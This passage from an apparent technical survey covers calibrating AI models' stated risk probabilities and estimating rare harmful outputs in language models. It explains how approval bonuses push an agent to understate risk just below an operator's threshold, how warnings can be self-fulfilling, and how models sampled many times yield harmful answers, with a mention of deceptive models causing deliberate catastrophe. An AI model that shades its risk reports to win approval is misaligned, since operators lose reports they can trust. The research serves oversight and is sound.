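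The scale could include finer levels, such as 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The models in the other two studies can already state any decimal. A model might give a sensible figure for a rare accident by reasoning from published statistics. But these rewards do little or nothing to improve accuracy at such low probabilities, and none of the three studies measures that accuracy. RLCR's calibration became much worse on unfamiliar tasks even at moderate probabilities, so it would be risky to assume that a model calibrated on common events is also calibrated on events thousands of times rarer.

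Words are an even coarser scale. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models attach higher numbers than people do to both positive and negative expressions of probability. Asking the models to explain their choices doesn't reliably fix this. Li and colleagues had their trained Llama express its uncertainty in words, which GPT-4o then translated into percentages. The average ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.11 when the model stated percentages directly.

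### Tests on extreme and unlikely outcomes

Some recent tests come closer to the outcomes that matter for safety. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 30 language models on forecasts of quantities such as measles cases, house prices and the treasuries of simulated civilisations in a strategy game. The models stated five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and the researchers scored them with the CRPS.

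In the game, models with higher scores on general benchmarks made better forecasts at the shortest horizon but worse ones at the longest. The rank correlation between general capability and forecast quality fell from 0.67 to −0.42. Most of the decline came from the 90% quantile. More capable models detected rapid growth and extrapolated it further, so this quantile was much too high when growth stopped. In simulated epidemics with the same pattern of fast growth and sudden decline, the correlation was −0.62. When the growth was linear instead, it was 0.61.

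On yes-or-no questions about the same game, more capable models instead seemed better, with a correlation of 0.45 at long horizons under the Brier score. A Brier score at one threshold gives almost the same penalty to a forecast that is slightly too high and one that is a million times too high, if both are well above the threshold. In one case, a model forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its median forecast was still about seven million times the eventual value.

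Telling the models what the data described reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. For measles, the more capable models gave high 90% quantiles, which were closer to actual epidemic peaks but scored worse on average because most seasons were mild. So the finding doesn't mean that capable models overlook disasters. It also concerns values that should be exceeded one time in ten, and provides little evidence about those that should be exceeded one time in 1,000.

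Other evidence points to tails that are too thin. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), models gave a range for a numerical answer and a probability that the range contained the true value. The ranges contained the true value less often than those probabilities implied, as if the models had cut off the ends of the distribution. Someone who used such a range to estimate the chance of an extreme outcome would get too low a number.

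For some of the most serious risks, there are no outcomes to score probabilities against. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, and let them use as many decimal places as they needed. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

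The models' agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. About a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the training texts, including published polls. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but more expensive models gave higher ones, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Without outcomes, nobody can tell which estimates are more accurate.

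Researchers can avoid the shortage of outcomes by creating events whose probabilities they know. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) takes questions whose answers are numbers between 25 and 75, treats each number as a percentage and draws a random yes-or-no outcome with that probability. The model trains only on the outcomes, as it would with real events, but the researchers know the correct probability for every question. A similar test could use events with a probability of one in 100,000, such as a described sequence of equipment failures with known rates. Evaluators could compare the model's report with the known probability without waiting for the event to happen. Training on outcomes would still require hundreds of thousands of draws, and success would show only that a model can work out and state a small probability when the rates are known.

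## When the report has other consequences

A strictly proper loss makes the true probability the best report only if nothing else depends on the report. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated part of this condition in 1956, when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. Systems that guard against harm often violate the condition. Users may dislike alarms, a warning may prevent the harm, and nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have been harmful.

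### A cost for raising the alarm

Suppose raters dislike alarming answers, so that training adds a small cost λr to the squared loss. The slope of the expected total is 2(r − p) + λ, and the best report is

r = p − λ/2

With λ = 0.002, the best report for any true risk of 0.001 or less is 0. A user who knows λ can correct the positive reports by adding 0.001, but can't tell apart the risks reported as 0.

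Under log loss, the slope is (r − p)/(r(1 − r)) + λ, and for small risks the best report is about p/(1 + λ). With the same λ, the best report for a risk of 0.001 is 0.000998. A λ 250 times as large would lower it only to about 0.00067.

The same calculation works for any smooth side cost h(r) and any weight function w. The slope of the expected total is w(r)(r − p) + h′(r), so a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

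r = p − h′(r)/w(r)

The true probability is the best report at every p only if h′ is zero everywhere, which means that the side cost is constant. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove this and trace it to classical results on scoring rules. The formula also explains why log loss holds up better for rare events. Its weight is about 1/r near zero, so the shift shrinks along with the risk. Squared loss has the same weight everywhere, so a given side cost moves a risk of 0.001 by as much as a risk of 0.5. (RLCR's extra reward for correct answers does no such damage, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.)

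Side rewards can be less obvious than a dislike of alarms. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers forecasters who are paid once the outcome is known and prefer to be paid early. Suppose a harm would become known at once, but its absence only after ten years. A forecaster who discounts the future by 5% a year gives the harm 1.63 times as much weight as its absence, and her best report for a risk of 0.001 is 0.0016. A contest with a single prize distorts reports in the other direction. If one forecaster reports the true risk of 0.001 and her rival reports 0, the rival wins 99.9% of the time.

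### A bonus for approval

Lovén and colleagues study an agent that reports its confidence that an action will succeed. It may act alone only if the reported confidence reaches a threshold, and it earns a reward for acting.

The same problem arises with harm. Suppose an operator approves an action if its reported risk is at most t, and approval gives the model a bonus b. If the true risk p is above t, reporting t instead of p adds (p − t)² to the expected squared loss. The model therefore does better by understating the risk whenever (p − t)² is less than b. With t = 0.001 and b = 0.0001, its best report is 0.001 for every true risk between 0.001 and 0.011. Under log loss with the same bonus, the model benefits from understating only for true risks up to about 0.0015.

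The operator could use a stricter threshold. Lovén and colleagues prove that this restores the right decisions under squared loss if approval is worth the same for every action and the bonus is small enough. Here the stricter threshold would be t − √b, which is negative unless b is at most t², or one millionth. With b = 0.0001, even an operator who approved only reports of exactly zero would let through actions with risks of up to 1%.

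The trilemma in the paper's title is that no agent can always choose the most useful action, always report its true chance of success and always get approval. It assumes that for some tasks the most useful action has a chance of success below the threshold. An honest report about such an action leads to rejection, which is what the threshold is for, so the trilemma itself is not very surprising. The incentive to exaggerate matters more, and it depends on further assumptions:

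- Approval must be worth something to the agent. Developers can often avoid this.
- The agent must know its chance of success, or training must act as if it did.
- Calibration must hold for each task separately. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the agent has a 95% chance of success on half of its tasks and 75% on the other half. If it always reports 85%, it is calibrated in the ordinary sense and always gets approval. Lovén and colleagues reply that such reports are useless for deciding about a particular task.

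Training may also fail to find the exaggerated report. With a sharp threshold, a slight exaggeration reduces accuracy and brings no bonus, so a model that starts out honest and changes in small steps may stay honest. Lovén and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning under squared loss pushes the average report upwards if the reports vary randomly and symmetrically around it. They also give an example with asymmetric variation in which training pushes the average down.

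Their experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. The model answered each task up to 32 times, and the researchers computed its confidence from the probabilities of its tokens. They then selected the answer with the best total of Brier score and approval bonus. With 32 answers and no bonus, selection halved the average Brier score. With the largest bonus, the score was 41% higher than without one. On tasks that the model usually failed, the confidences of the selected answers clustered just above the threshold. Two other models gave similar results. The researchers added the bonus to the selection rule and did not train a model on the combined reward, so the experiment shows how large the distortion can be, but not whether training would produce it.

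One remedy is to have a separate model report the confidence and to reward it only for accuracy. This model must know as much about the action as the agent does. Lovén and colleagues note that small errors in its reports matter much more for safety than for the average score. If the typical error is σ, the share of tasks on the wrong side of the threshold grows in proportion to σ, while the squared loss grows in proportion to σ², which is much smaller than σ when σ is small.

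### Warnings that change the risk

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. Sometimes the change is the purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it.

Suppose people take more care when they hear a higher number, so that a report of r makes the probability of harm 0.1 − 0.5r, or zero once r exceeds 0.2. A report is self-consistent if it is true after people have reacted to it. Solving r = 0.1 − 0.5r gives a self-consistent report of about 0.067. But the expected squared loss is

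(0.1 − 0.5r)(1 − r)² + (0.9 + 0.5r)r² = 0.1 − 0.7r + 2r²

which is lowest at r = 0.175.

| Report | Probability of harm after the report | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| 0.175 | 0.0125 | 0.039 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.040 |

The best report is 14 times the actual risk. Normally the report can't affect the variance of the outcome, but here a higher report makes the harm rarer and the outcome easier to predict. This gain outweighs the lost accuracy. Log loss has the same problem. It is lowest at a report of about 0.14, where harm occurs 3% of the time.

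An operator might welcome an exaggeration that prevents harm, but the same incentive can cause harm. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it reports r, the probability of a run becomes

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Squared loss is lowest at a report of 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely. Log loss is lowest at about 97%, which makes a run almost as likely.

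Even a small influence of the report on the risk matters when the risk is small. If raising the report by a small amount d changes the risk by sd, the best report under squared loss differs from the resulting risk by s(1 − 2r)/2, or about s/2 for rare events. With s = −0.01, the report is too high by about 0.005, an error five times as large as a risk of 0.001. Under log loss, the report would be only about 7% too high. If warnings raise the risk instead, the best report is too low, and under squared loss it can easily be 0.

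### Why no proper rule solves this

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees a self-consistent report. For every such rule and every probability r* strictly between 0 and 1, people could react in a way that makes r* the only self-consistent report but gives another report a lower expected loss.

To see why, suppose the true probability always equals the report r. The expected loss is then a strictly concave function of r for every strictly proper rule, such as r(1 − r) for squared loss, so some report on at least one side of r* has a lower expected loss than r*. Now suppose people's reactions pull the true probability very slightly from r towards r*. This makes r* the only self-consistent report, but it barely changes the expected losses, so that other report still has a lower expected loss than r*.

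If people's reaction to the report is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the best report is almost never both self-consistent and strictly between 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. On average, the best forecast under squared loss was 0.10 away from the distribution it produced.

### Remedies for performative reports

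For yes-or-no events, some unusual scoring rules with exponentially growing weight functions keep the error as small as desired if the report's influence is limited. To keep the error below 0.01 when the slope s is at most 0.5 in size, the weight at t must be proportional to e^(50t). Errors near 2/3 then count over 4,000 times as much as errors near 1/2, so a trained model might learn very little about some probabilities. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

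Another remedy is for developers to collect outcomes under the current model, hold them fixed, train a new model on them and repeat. In the warning example, a first report of 0 leads to a risk of 0.1, so the next model reports 0.1. Later models report 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0625, approaching 0.067. This fails if people react too strongly to the report. If the risk were 0.1 − 1.5r, or zero where that is negative, the reports would keep alternating between 0 and 0.1.

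Ordinary training on past outcomes gives a model no direct incentive to influence them, and Scientist AI protects this property by banning training signals from released answers. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways the incentive could return. A model might search among possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Developers might also keep whichever models scored best during deployment, unintentionally selecting for influence.

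Boeken and colleagues propose to score an estimate of the regret instead of the loss. The regret in the warning example is (r − (0.1 − 0.5r))², which is zero only at the self-consistent report. If n cases under the same conditions receive the report r, and harm occurs in a share q of them, an unbiased estimate of the regret is

(q − r)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the part of the squared difference due to chance. Two cases are enough in principle, but for a rare harm nearly every small group contains no harm, so the estimate would be very noisy.

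The last remedy is to make the forecast conditional on what people do. Boeken and colleagues imagine that officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases is above one half, and that distancing always prevents them. Then every unconditional forecast is wrong, but a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action that people choose. Conditional forecasts create another difficulty, because people choose only one action and see only its outcome.

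### Outcomes that blocking hides

If an operator blocks an action because a guard model reported a high risk, the action has no outcome to compare with the report. Any rule for scoring the report without that outcome can distort the incentives. Suppose the operator blocks every action with a reported risk above 0.1%, and one action has a true risk of 5%.

- If blocked actions have a loss of zero, every report above 0.001 is equally good, and blocking avoids all loss.
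- If blocked actions count as harmless, the best report is just above 0.001, with a squared loss of about one millionth. The honest report has a loss of 0.0025.
- If blocked actions count as harmful, the best report is 1.

A model trained on past records doesn't have these incentives directly, but it has no data on the kinds of action that operators always block. The records can also bias its estimates for other kinds of action. If human reviewers stop 90% of harmful actions because of warning signs that the model can't see, the rate of harm among released actions will be about a tenth of the true risk, and the model will learn the lower figure.

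Choosing between several actions causes a similar problem. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one action has a 50% chance of success, another has a 25% chance, and a decision maker takes the one with the higher forecast. An honest expert has an expected squared loss of 0.25. If she claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the worse one, so her expected loss falls to 0.19 and nobody tests her false claim. For harms with a risk below 50%, the safer action is also the more predictable one, so this incentive would lead experts to exaggerate their warnings about useful actions that carry a little risk.

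### Randomised release

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, propose a solution that relies on chance. The decision maker takes every action with some positive probability, and divides the loss by the probability of the action she took. Losses of this kind are called decision scoring rules. If she releases an action with probability π and its expected loss on release is L, the expected score is

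π × (L/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = L

The release probability cancels out, so an expert can't gain by changing it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that the underlying loss can be any strictly proper one. An operator could release a random 1% of the actions that her guard would block, and multiply their losses by 100.

The obvious cost is that some released actions will cause harm. The calculation in the section on rare events shows how many. Suppose a report is k times the true risk, and the risk is small. Before the average squared loss shows the report to be worse than the truth by two standard errors, the expected number of harms is

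16/(k − 1)²

This doesn't depend on the share of actions released. A smaller share only means that the harms take longer to occur.

| Report for a true risk of 0.001 | Releases needed | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 0.002 | 16,000 | 16 |
| 0.0005 | 64,000 | 64 |

Random release can therefore expose a tenfold exaggeration after relatively few harms, but checking a report to within a factor of two means allowing many. An operator may accept this if the harm is a minor software fault, but usually can't if it is a death.

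Hudson adds practical objections. People often can't commit to taking a very bad action, even with a tiny probability, and they may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each action. Very small release probabilities also require huge amounts of data.

### Scoring decisions or competing predictors

Another approach is to reward the predictor for the result of the decision. The scheme described earlier does this for a threshold of 0.001. It gives 1 point for releasing a harmless action, −999 for releasing a harmful one and 0 for blocking, so the operator never needs to know what a blocked action would have done.

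Boeken and colleagues call this a utility score. It encourages the right decision but not an exact probability, since all reports on the same side of the threshold get the same score. If they know a minimum difference in value between any two actions, they can add a small strictly proper score to make the forecast for the chosen action exact. Utility scores still don't provide the missing data, so a model that wrongly blocks a safe kind of action keeps scoring 0 and gets no data on what it would have scored by allowing it.

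Hudson proposes making two or more predictors compete, with each scored on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action, because that makes the task easier for all the predictors. In a simulation with eight actions, predictors trained this way became more accurate about all eight. Predictors trained for their own accuracy learned to influence which action was chosen, and their forecasts for the actions as a whole got worse.

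The method has weaknesses as a safeguard against rare harm. Hudson's main theorem assumes every predictor has access to the true probabilities. It also assumes the decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast, so a guard built this way would release an action if either of two predictors wrongly forecast that it was safe. Hudson shows that other decision rules, such as averaging two forecasts, can also work. But if training on the same data leads both predictors to overestimate the risk of the same blocked action, the competition gives neither an incentive to correct the error.

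## Estimating a model's rare harmful outputs from outside

A developer who doesn't trust a model's stated probabilities can instead estimate from its behaviour how often it produces a harmful output, such as working instructions for a poison. No model has to report anything, so there is no incentive to distort reports. When the event is too rare for ordinary testing to detect, Wu and Hilton (2024) call this low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. This approach works only for harms that a program or a person can recognise in the output.

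Tiny probabilities matter because a deployed model answers far more queries than any test contains. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which produces an average of one harmful answer a day.

### Random inputs and random outputs

If a language model always picks the most probable next token, the same input always produces the same output, and only the choice of input is random. The probability of harm is then the probability of drawing an input that leads to a harmful output.

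Chatbots usually draw each token at random instead, according to the model's probabilities. A question asked repeatedly may then get a thousand refusals before it gets a harmful answer, so each question has its own probability of producing one.

Hilton (2025) notes in the talk *Low probability estimation* that random draws can be treated as an extra part of the input, so the same mathematics covers harmful outputs that depend on the question and those that depend on the draw. But the two cases call for different precautions. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful. If 1% of questions always get a harmful answer, a developer can block those questions. If every question gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, there are no particular questions to block, and anyone who asks often enough will get a harmful answer.

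### Four ways to estimate a small probability

Plain sampling runs the model many times and counts the harmful outputs. If 10,000 runs contain none, the true probability could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. By the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-billion event requires about 3 billion runs.

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which the harmful event is more common, and corrects for the change. Each harmful sample gets a weight, which is its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes every harmful sample 100,000 times as likely. Then 1,000 samples will contain about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.00001, and the estimate is

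100 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = 0.000001

Plain sampling would need 100 million runs to find as many. But as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, evaluators can only build a good new distribution if they already know a lot about where the failures are. If half of the risk comes from a kind of failure that the new distribution almost never produces, the estimate will usually be about half the true value. If the new distribution misses every kind of failure, the estimate will be zero.

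Wu and Hilton's own method recombines activations, the numbers a network computes internally for each input. It splits each input's activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs, then pairs every first part with every second part. Suppose an output is harmful exactly when both parts are high, and that among 1,000 inputs, the first part is high for ten and the second for ten others. None of these inputs produces a harmful output, but 100 of the million combinations would, so the method estimates a probability of 0.0001. A sorting step avoids checking each pair separately. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In this example, if a high first part always prevented a high second part, the true probability would be zero.

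Splitting breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. If a score must pass 30 levels, and half of the remaining samples pass each one, the probability of passing them all is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. The evaluator starts with a population of samples, discards those below the first level, replaces them with copies of the rest, makes small random changes to the population, and then repeats the procedure at the next level. Splitting needs a score that rises gradually towards the harmful event and random changes that keep the samples realistic.

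### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) built a benchmark for checking such estimates. It uses three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs are random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. An arbitrary token stands in for a harmful output, and the task is to estimate how often the model gives that token the highest score.

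The reference values came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. The 256 tokens selected from these results had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually have produced no instances of a given token.

Both versions of importance sampling did better than recombination, which did better than fitting a bell curve to the scores. The version that treats each token position separately did better on the smaller models, and the version that allows for interactions between tokens on the larger ones.

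These results depend on an adjustment that uses the reference probabilities, which nobody knows for a real harm. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many of the estimates were zero. They therefore replaced each method's estimates x with ax^c + b, choosing the constants to fit the reference probabilities.

### The shifted-power loss

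Parulekar and Liu returned to the benchmark in July 2026 with a loss that doesn't need this adjustment. Its weight function is

w(t) = (t + ε)^(−a)

where ε is a tiny positive number. Without ε, these are the power weights from the earlier comparison of losses, with the Itakura–Saito loss at a = 2. With ε, the weight at zero is large but finite, and so is the regret of an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu multiply the regret for each target by p^(a − 2), where p is its true probability. An estimate that is ten times too high then counts about the same for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-100,000 event. Because the multiplier depends only on the true probability, it doesn't reward false estimates. But that probability must be known, so this form of the loss suits benchmarks better than real harms.

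The table gives the resulting loss for several estimates of a one-in-a-million probability, using Parulekar and Liu's values of ε (3.5 × 10⁻¹² for a = 1.5 and 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ for a = 2).

| Estimate | Loss with a = 1.5 | Loss with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| 0 | 1,065 | 3.0 million |

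With a = 1.5 the loss stays almost symmetric despite ε, and with a = 2 it punishes underestimates far more.

The loss for an estimate of zero is finite, but its size depends largely on the choice of ε. With a = 2, the loss is roughly p/ε, so making ε ten times smaller makes the loss ten times larger. The average loss of an estimator that often returns zero therefore depends mainly on ε. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that the leading estimator for each value of a stayed the same.

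### The best estimator depends on the loss

Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published code for recombination and added a splitting estimator that works on activations instead of text. It ranks sets of activations by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when this difference reaches zero. Each level keeps the best 40% of 2,000 sets, so reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

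The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. For importance sampling, it shows whichever version did better.

| Loss | Layers | Importance sampling | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | 1 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| a = 1.5 | 2 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| a = 1.5 | 4 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| a = 2 | 1 | 84,000 | 8 | 670 |
| a = 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| a = 2 | 4 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

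Splitting is best under the symmetric loss, though only barely for the two-layer model, and recombination is best under the loss that penalizes underestimates more. The ranking changes because recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from one token to the next, and some of its estimates are over 1,000 times too low. With a = 2, one estimate that is 1,000 times too low adds as much loss as about 170 estimates that are 1,000 times too high. The ranking also reverses between two older measures, with splitting better under squared differences between logarithms and recombination better under the Itakura–Saito loss.

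Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's tests but ranks last here, probably because its many estimates of zero now count in full and the coding error no longer affects recombination.

As in Jewson's examples, the losses differ only in how they rank imperfect estimates. A developer who fears underestimates can also multiply an estimator's values by a fixed factor, instead of choosing an estimator that happens to err high. Suppose a tenth of an estimator's values are 1,000 times too low and the rest are exact. With a = 2, its average loss is 99. Multiplying every value by ten reduces this to 11, and the developer knows exactly how large the safety margin is.

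Splitting's worst errors come from its assumptions about the activations. Random changes can produce activations that no text would cause, so the method needs a fitted distribution to keep them realistic. For hexadecimal strings and the two-layer model, 8% of the estimates in a small test were at least 1,000 times too low. This share rose to 92% with a bell curve, which makes extreme activations rarer. It fell to zero with a distribution that makes them more common. These strings also account for the near-tie in the two-layer model. On the other seven input distributions, splitting had an average loss of 19 with a = 1.5, compared with 52 for recombination.

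The reference values are uncertain for the least likely tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 2³² samples, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of 48%. Splitting is also slow. For the two-layer model, it took about seven minutes per token, while recombination took just over a second.

### Harmful answers to a fixed question

Angell and colleagues study the other kind of randomness. They gave five models with downloadable weights 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safety training. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. For each request, the table compares a single answer, made by choosing the highest-scoring token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

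| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen until the number of attempts reached about 1,000.

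With so many attempts, the judge's mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave any. The 18% for Olmo suggests that the actual error rate is lower. If the judge made mistakes equally often for every request and model, it could wrongly flag at most about one harmless answer in 50,000 without pushing Olmo's figure above 18%. Errors at that rate couldn't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

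Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with fewer samples by using importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model. They find a direction in the model's activations that separates refusals from compliance, and shift the activations toward compliance while the model writes. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered model. If the altered model differs too much from the original, the weights become very uneven and the estimate becomes noisy, so they sometimes blend the two models' probabilities or return to the original model after the first few tokens.

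This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas plain sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer in that many. But the comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on much smaller probabilities. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack.

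The estimates depend heavily on wording. When Phi-4 was asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, it was 19%. The rewordings were not designed as attacks, so ordinary users might write them. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be far from the probability of a harmful answer when another user words the same request differently.

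### Extrapolating to deployment scale

A developer usually wants to know the risk over all the queries that a model will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate it from a much smaller sample. They first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the answer shows the harmful behaviour. If a deployment has n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

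1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest probability is likely to rise as the number of queries grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Making the group ten times smaller reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.002, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have about 0.017. In practice, Jones and colleagues compute −log(−log p) for the ten highest elicitation probabilities and fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of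 the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

They tested the forecasts on queries meant to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the tests of the highest elicitation probability, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

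Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the forecast is usually too high. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores produces an overestimate on average for almost any realistic sample size. One reason is that chance variation in the scores flattens the fitted line, which makes very high scores look more common than they are. The overestimate grows if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, but shrinks and can turn into an underestimate if they become rare more slowly.

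The forecast can be far too low when a rare kind of query is much more dangerous than the rest. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a simulated agent must cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids are full of traps. The small sample contains 0.15 such grids on average, so there is an 86% chance that it has none, in which case the line fitted to it contains no information about the traps. The deployment contains three on average, so there is a 95% chance that it has at least one.

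Evaluators can't solve this by scoring estimates of how heavy the tail is, because no loss can recover that property. They can score the forecast itself, because it predicts a quantile, the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in 100,000. But the test must be large enough to contain such queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model to make its failures more predictable, with the squared error of the forecast as the loss. On its own, this loss often made models more predictable by making their failures worse, so they blocked changes that would increase a risk. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, the training made the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60 times smaller and greatly reduced the chance of a leak. But the training included the same rare kind of attack as the test, with different passwords, and developers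 can't include an attack they don't know about.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated to deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the sample, and drew the sample and the deployment queries from the same distribution. Real deployments may be millions of times as large, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. Angell and colleagues also predicted the risk of unseen queries well, using their own estimates for individual queries, but their deployment set was only about twice as large as their evaluation set, and rewordings of the same requests probably appeared in both.

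### Doubts about larger models

In *Low Probability Estimation*, former ARC researcher Matolcsi (2025) doubts that such methods will work for realistic harms. He imagines prompting ChatGPT with ten random words and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because so many different stories could lead to that ending. If the model can search the web, the estimate also depends on what it finds.

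Even a complete understanding of the model might not be enough to estimate how often it fails. In another of his examples, a model fails only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of failure is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 0.0002, or 25 million times as high. Which figure is right depends on how people write prompts, and evaluators can't learn that from the model's internal structure alone.

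The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimates are not achievable in general, but argues that they only need to be good enough to detect a model that causes a catastrophe deliberately. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive model would take one whenever it detected an opportunity. A rough estimate could therefore distinguish the two. The estimate should use all the information that the model has, or all the information that the training process used to produce the model. In the prompt example, the estimate would need to reflect a link between untruth and unkindness only if the model had learned that link.

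Matolcsi considers this position reasonable but hard to apply. He worked at ARC for a year and says he still can't explain what it means for an estimate to match what the training process "knows". If it means extracting a probability that the model uses in its own plans, he sees no difference from the older, unsolved problem of extracting a model's knowledge. He also recalls an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of a particular huge number. Any test distribution that people can construct today would give those factors negligible probability.

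ARC has identified flaws in its own early methods. One method models the activations of each layer in turn and discards information about how the network computed them. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no value, computes it again in the next layer and checks whether the two results agree. They always do, but this method would treat them as independent coin flips and estimate the probability of agreement as 50%.

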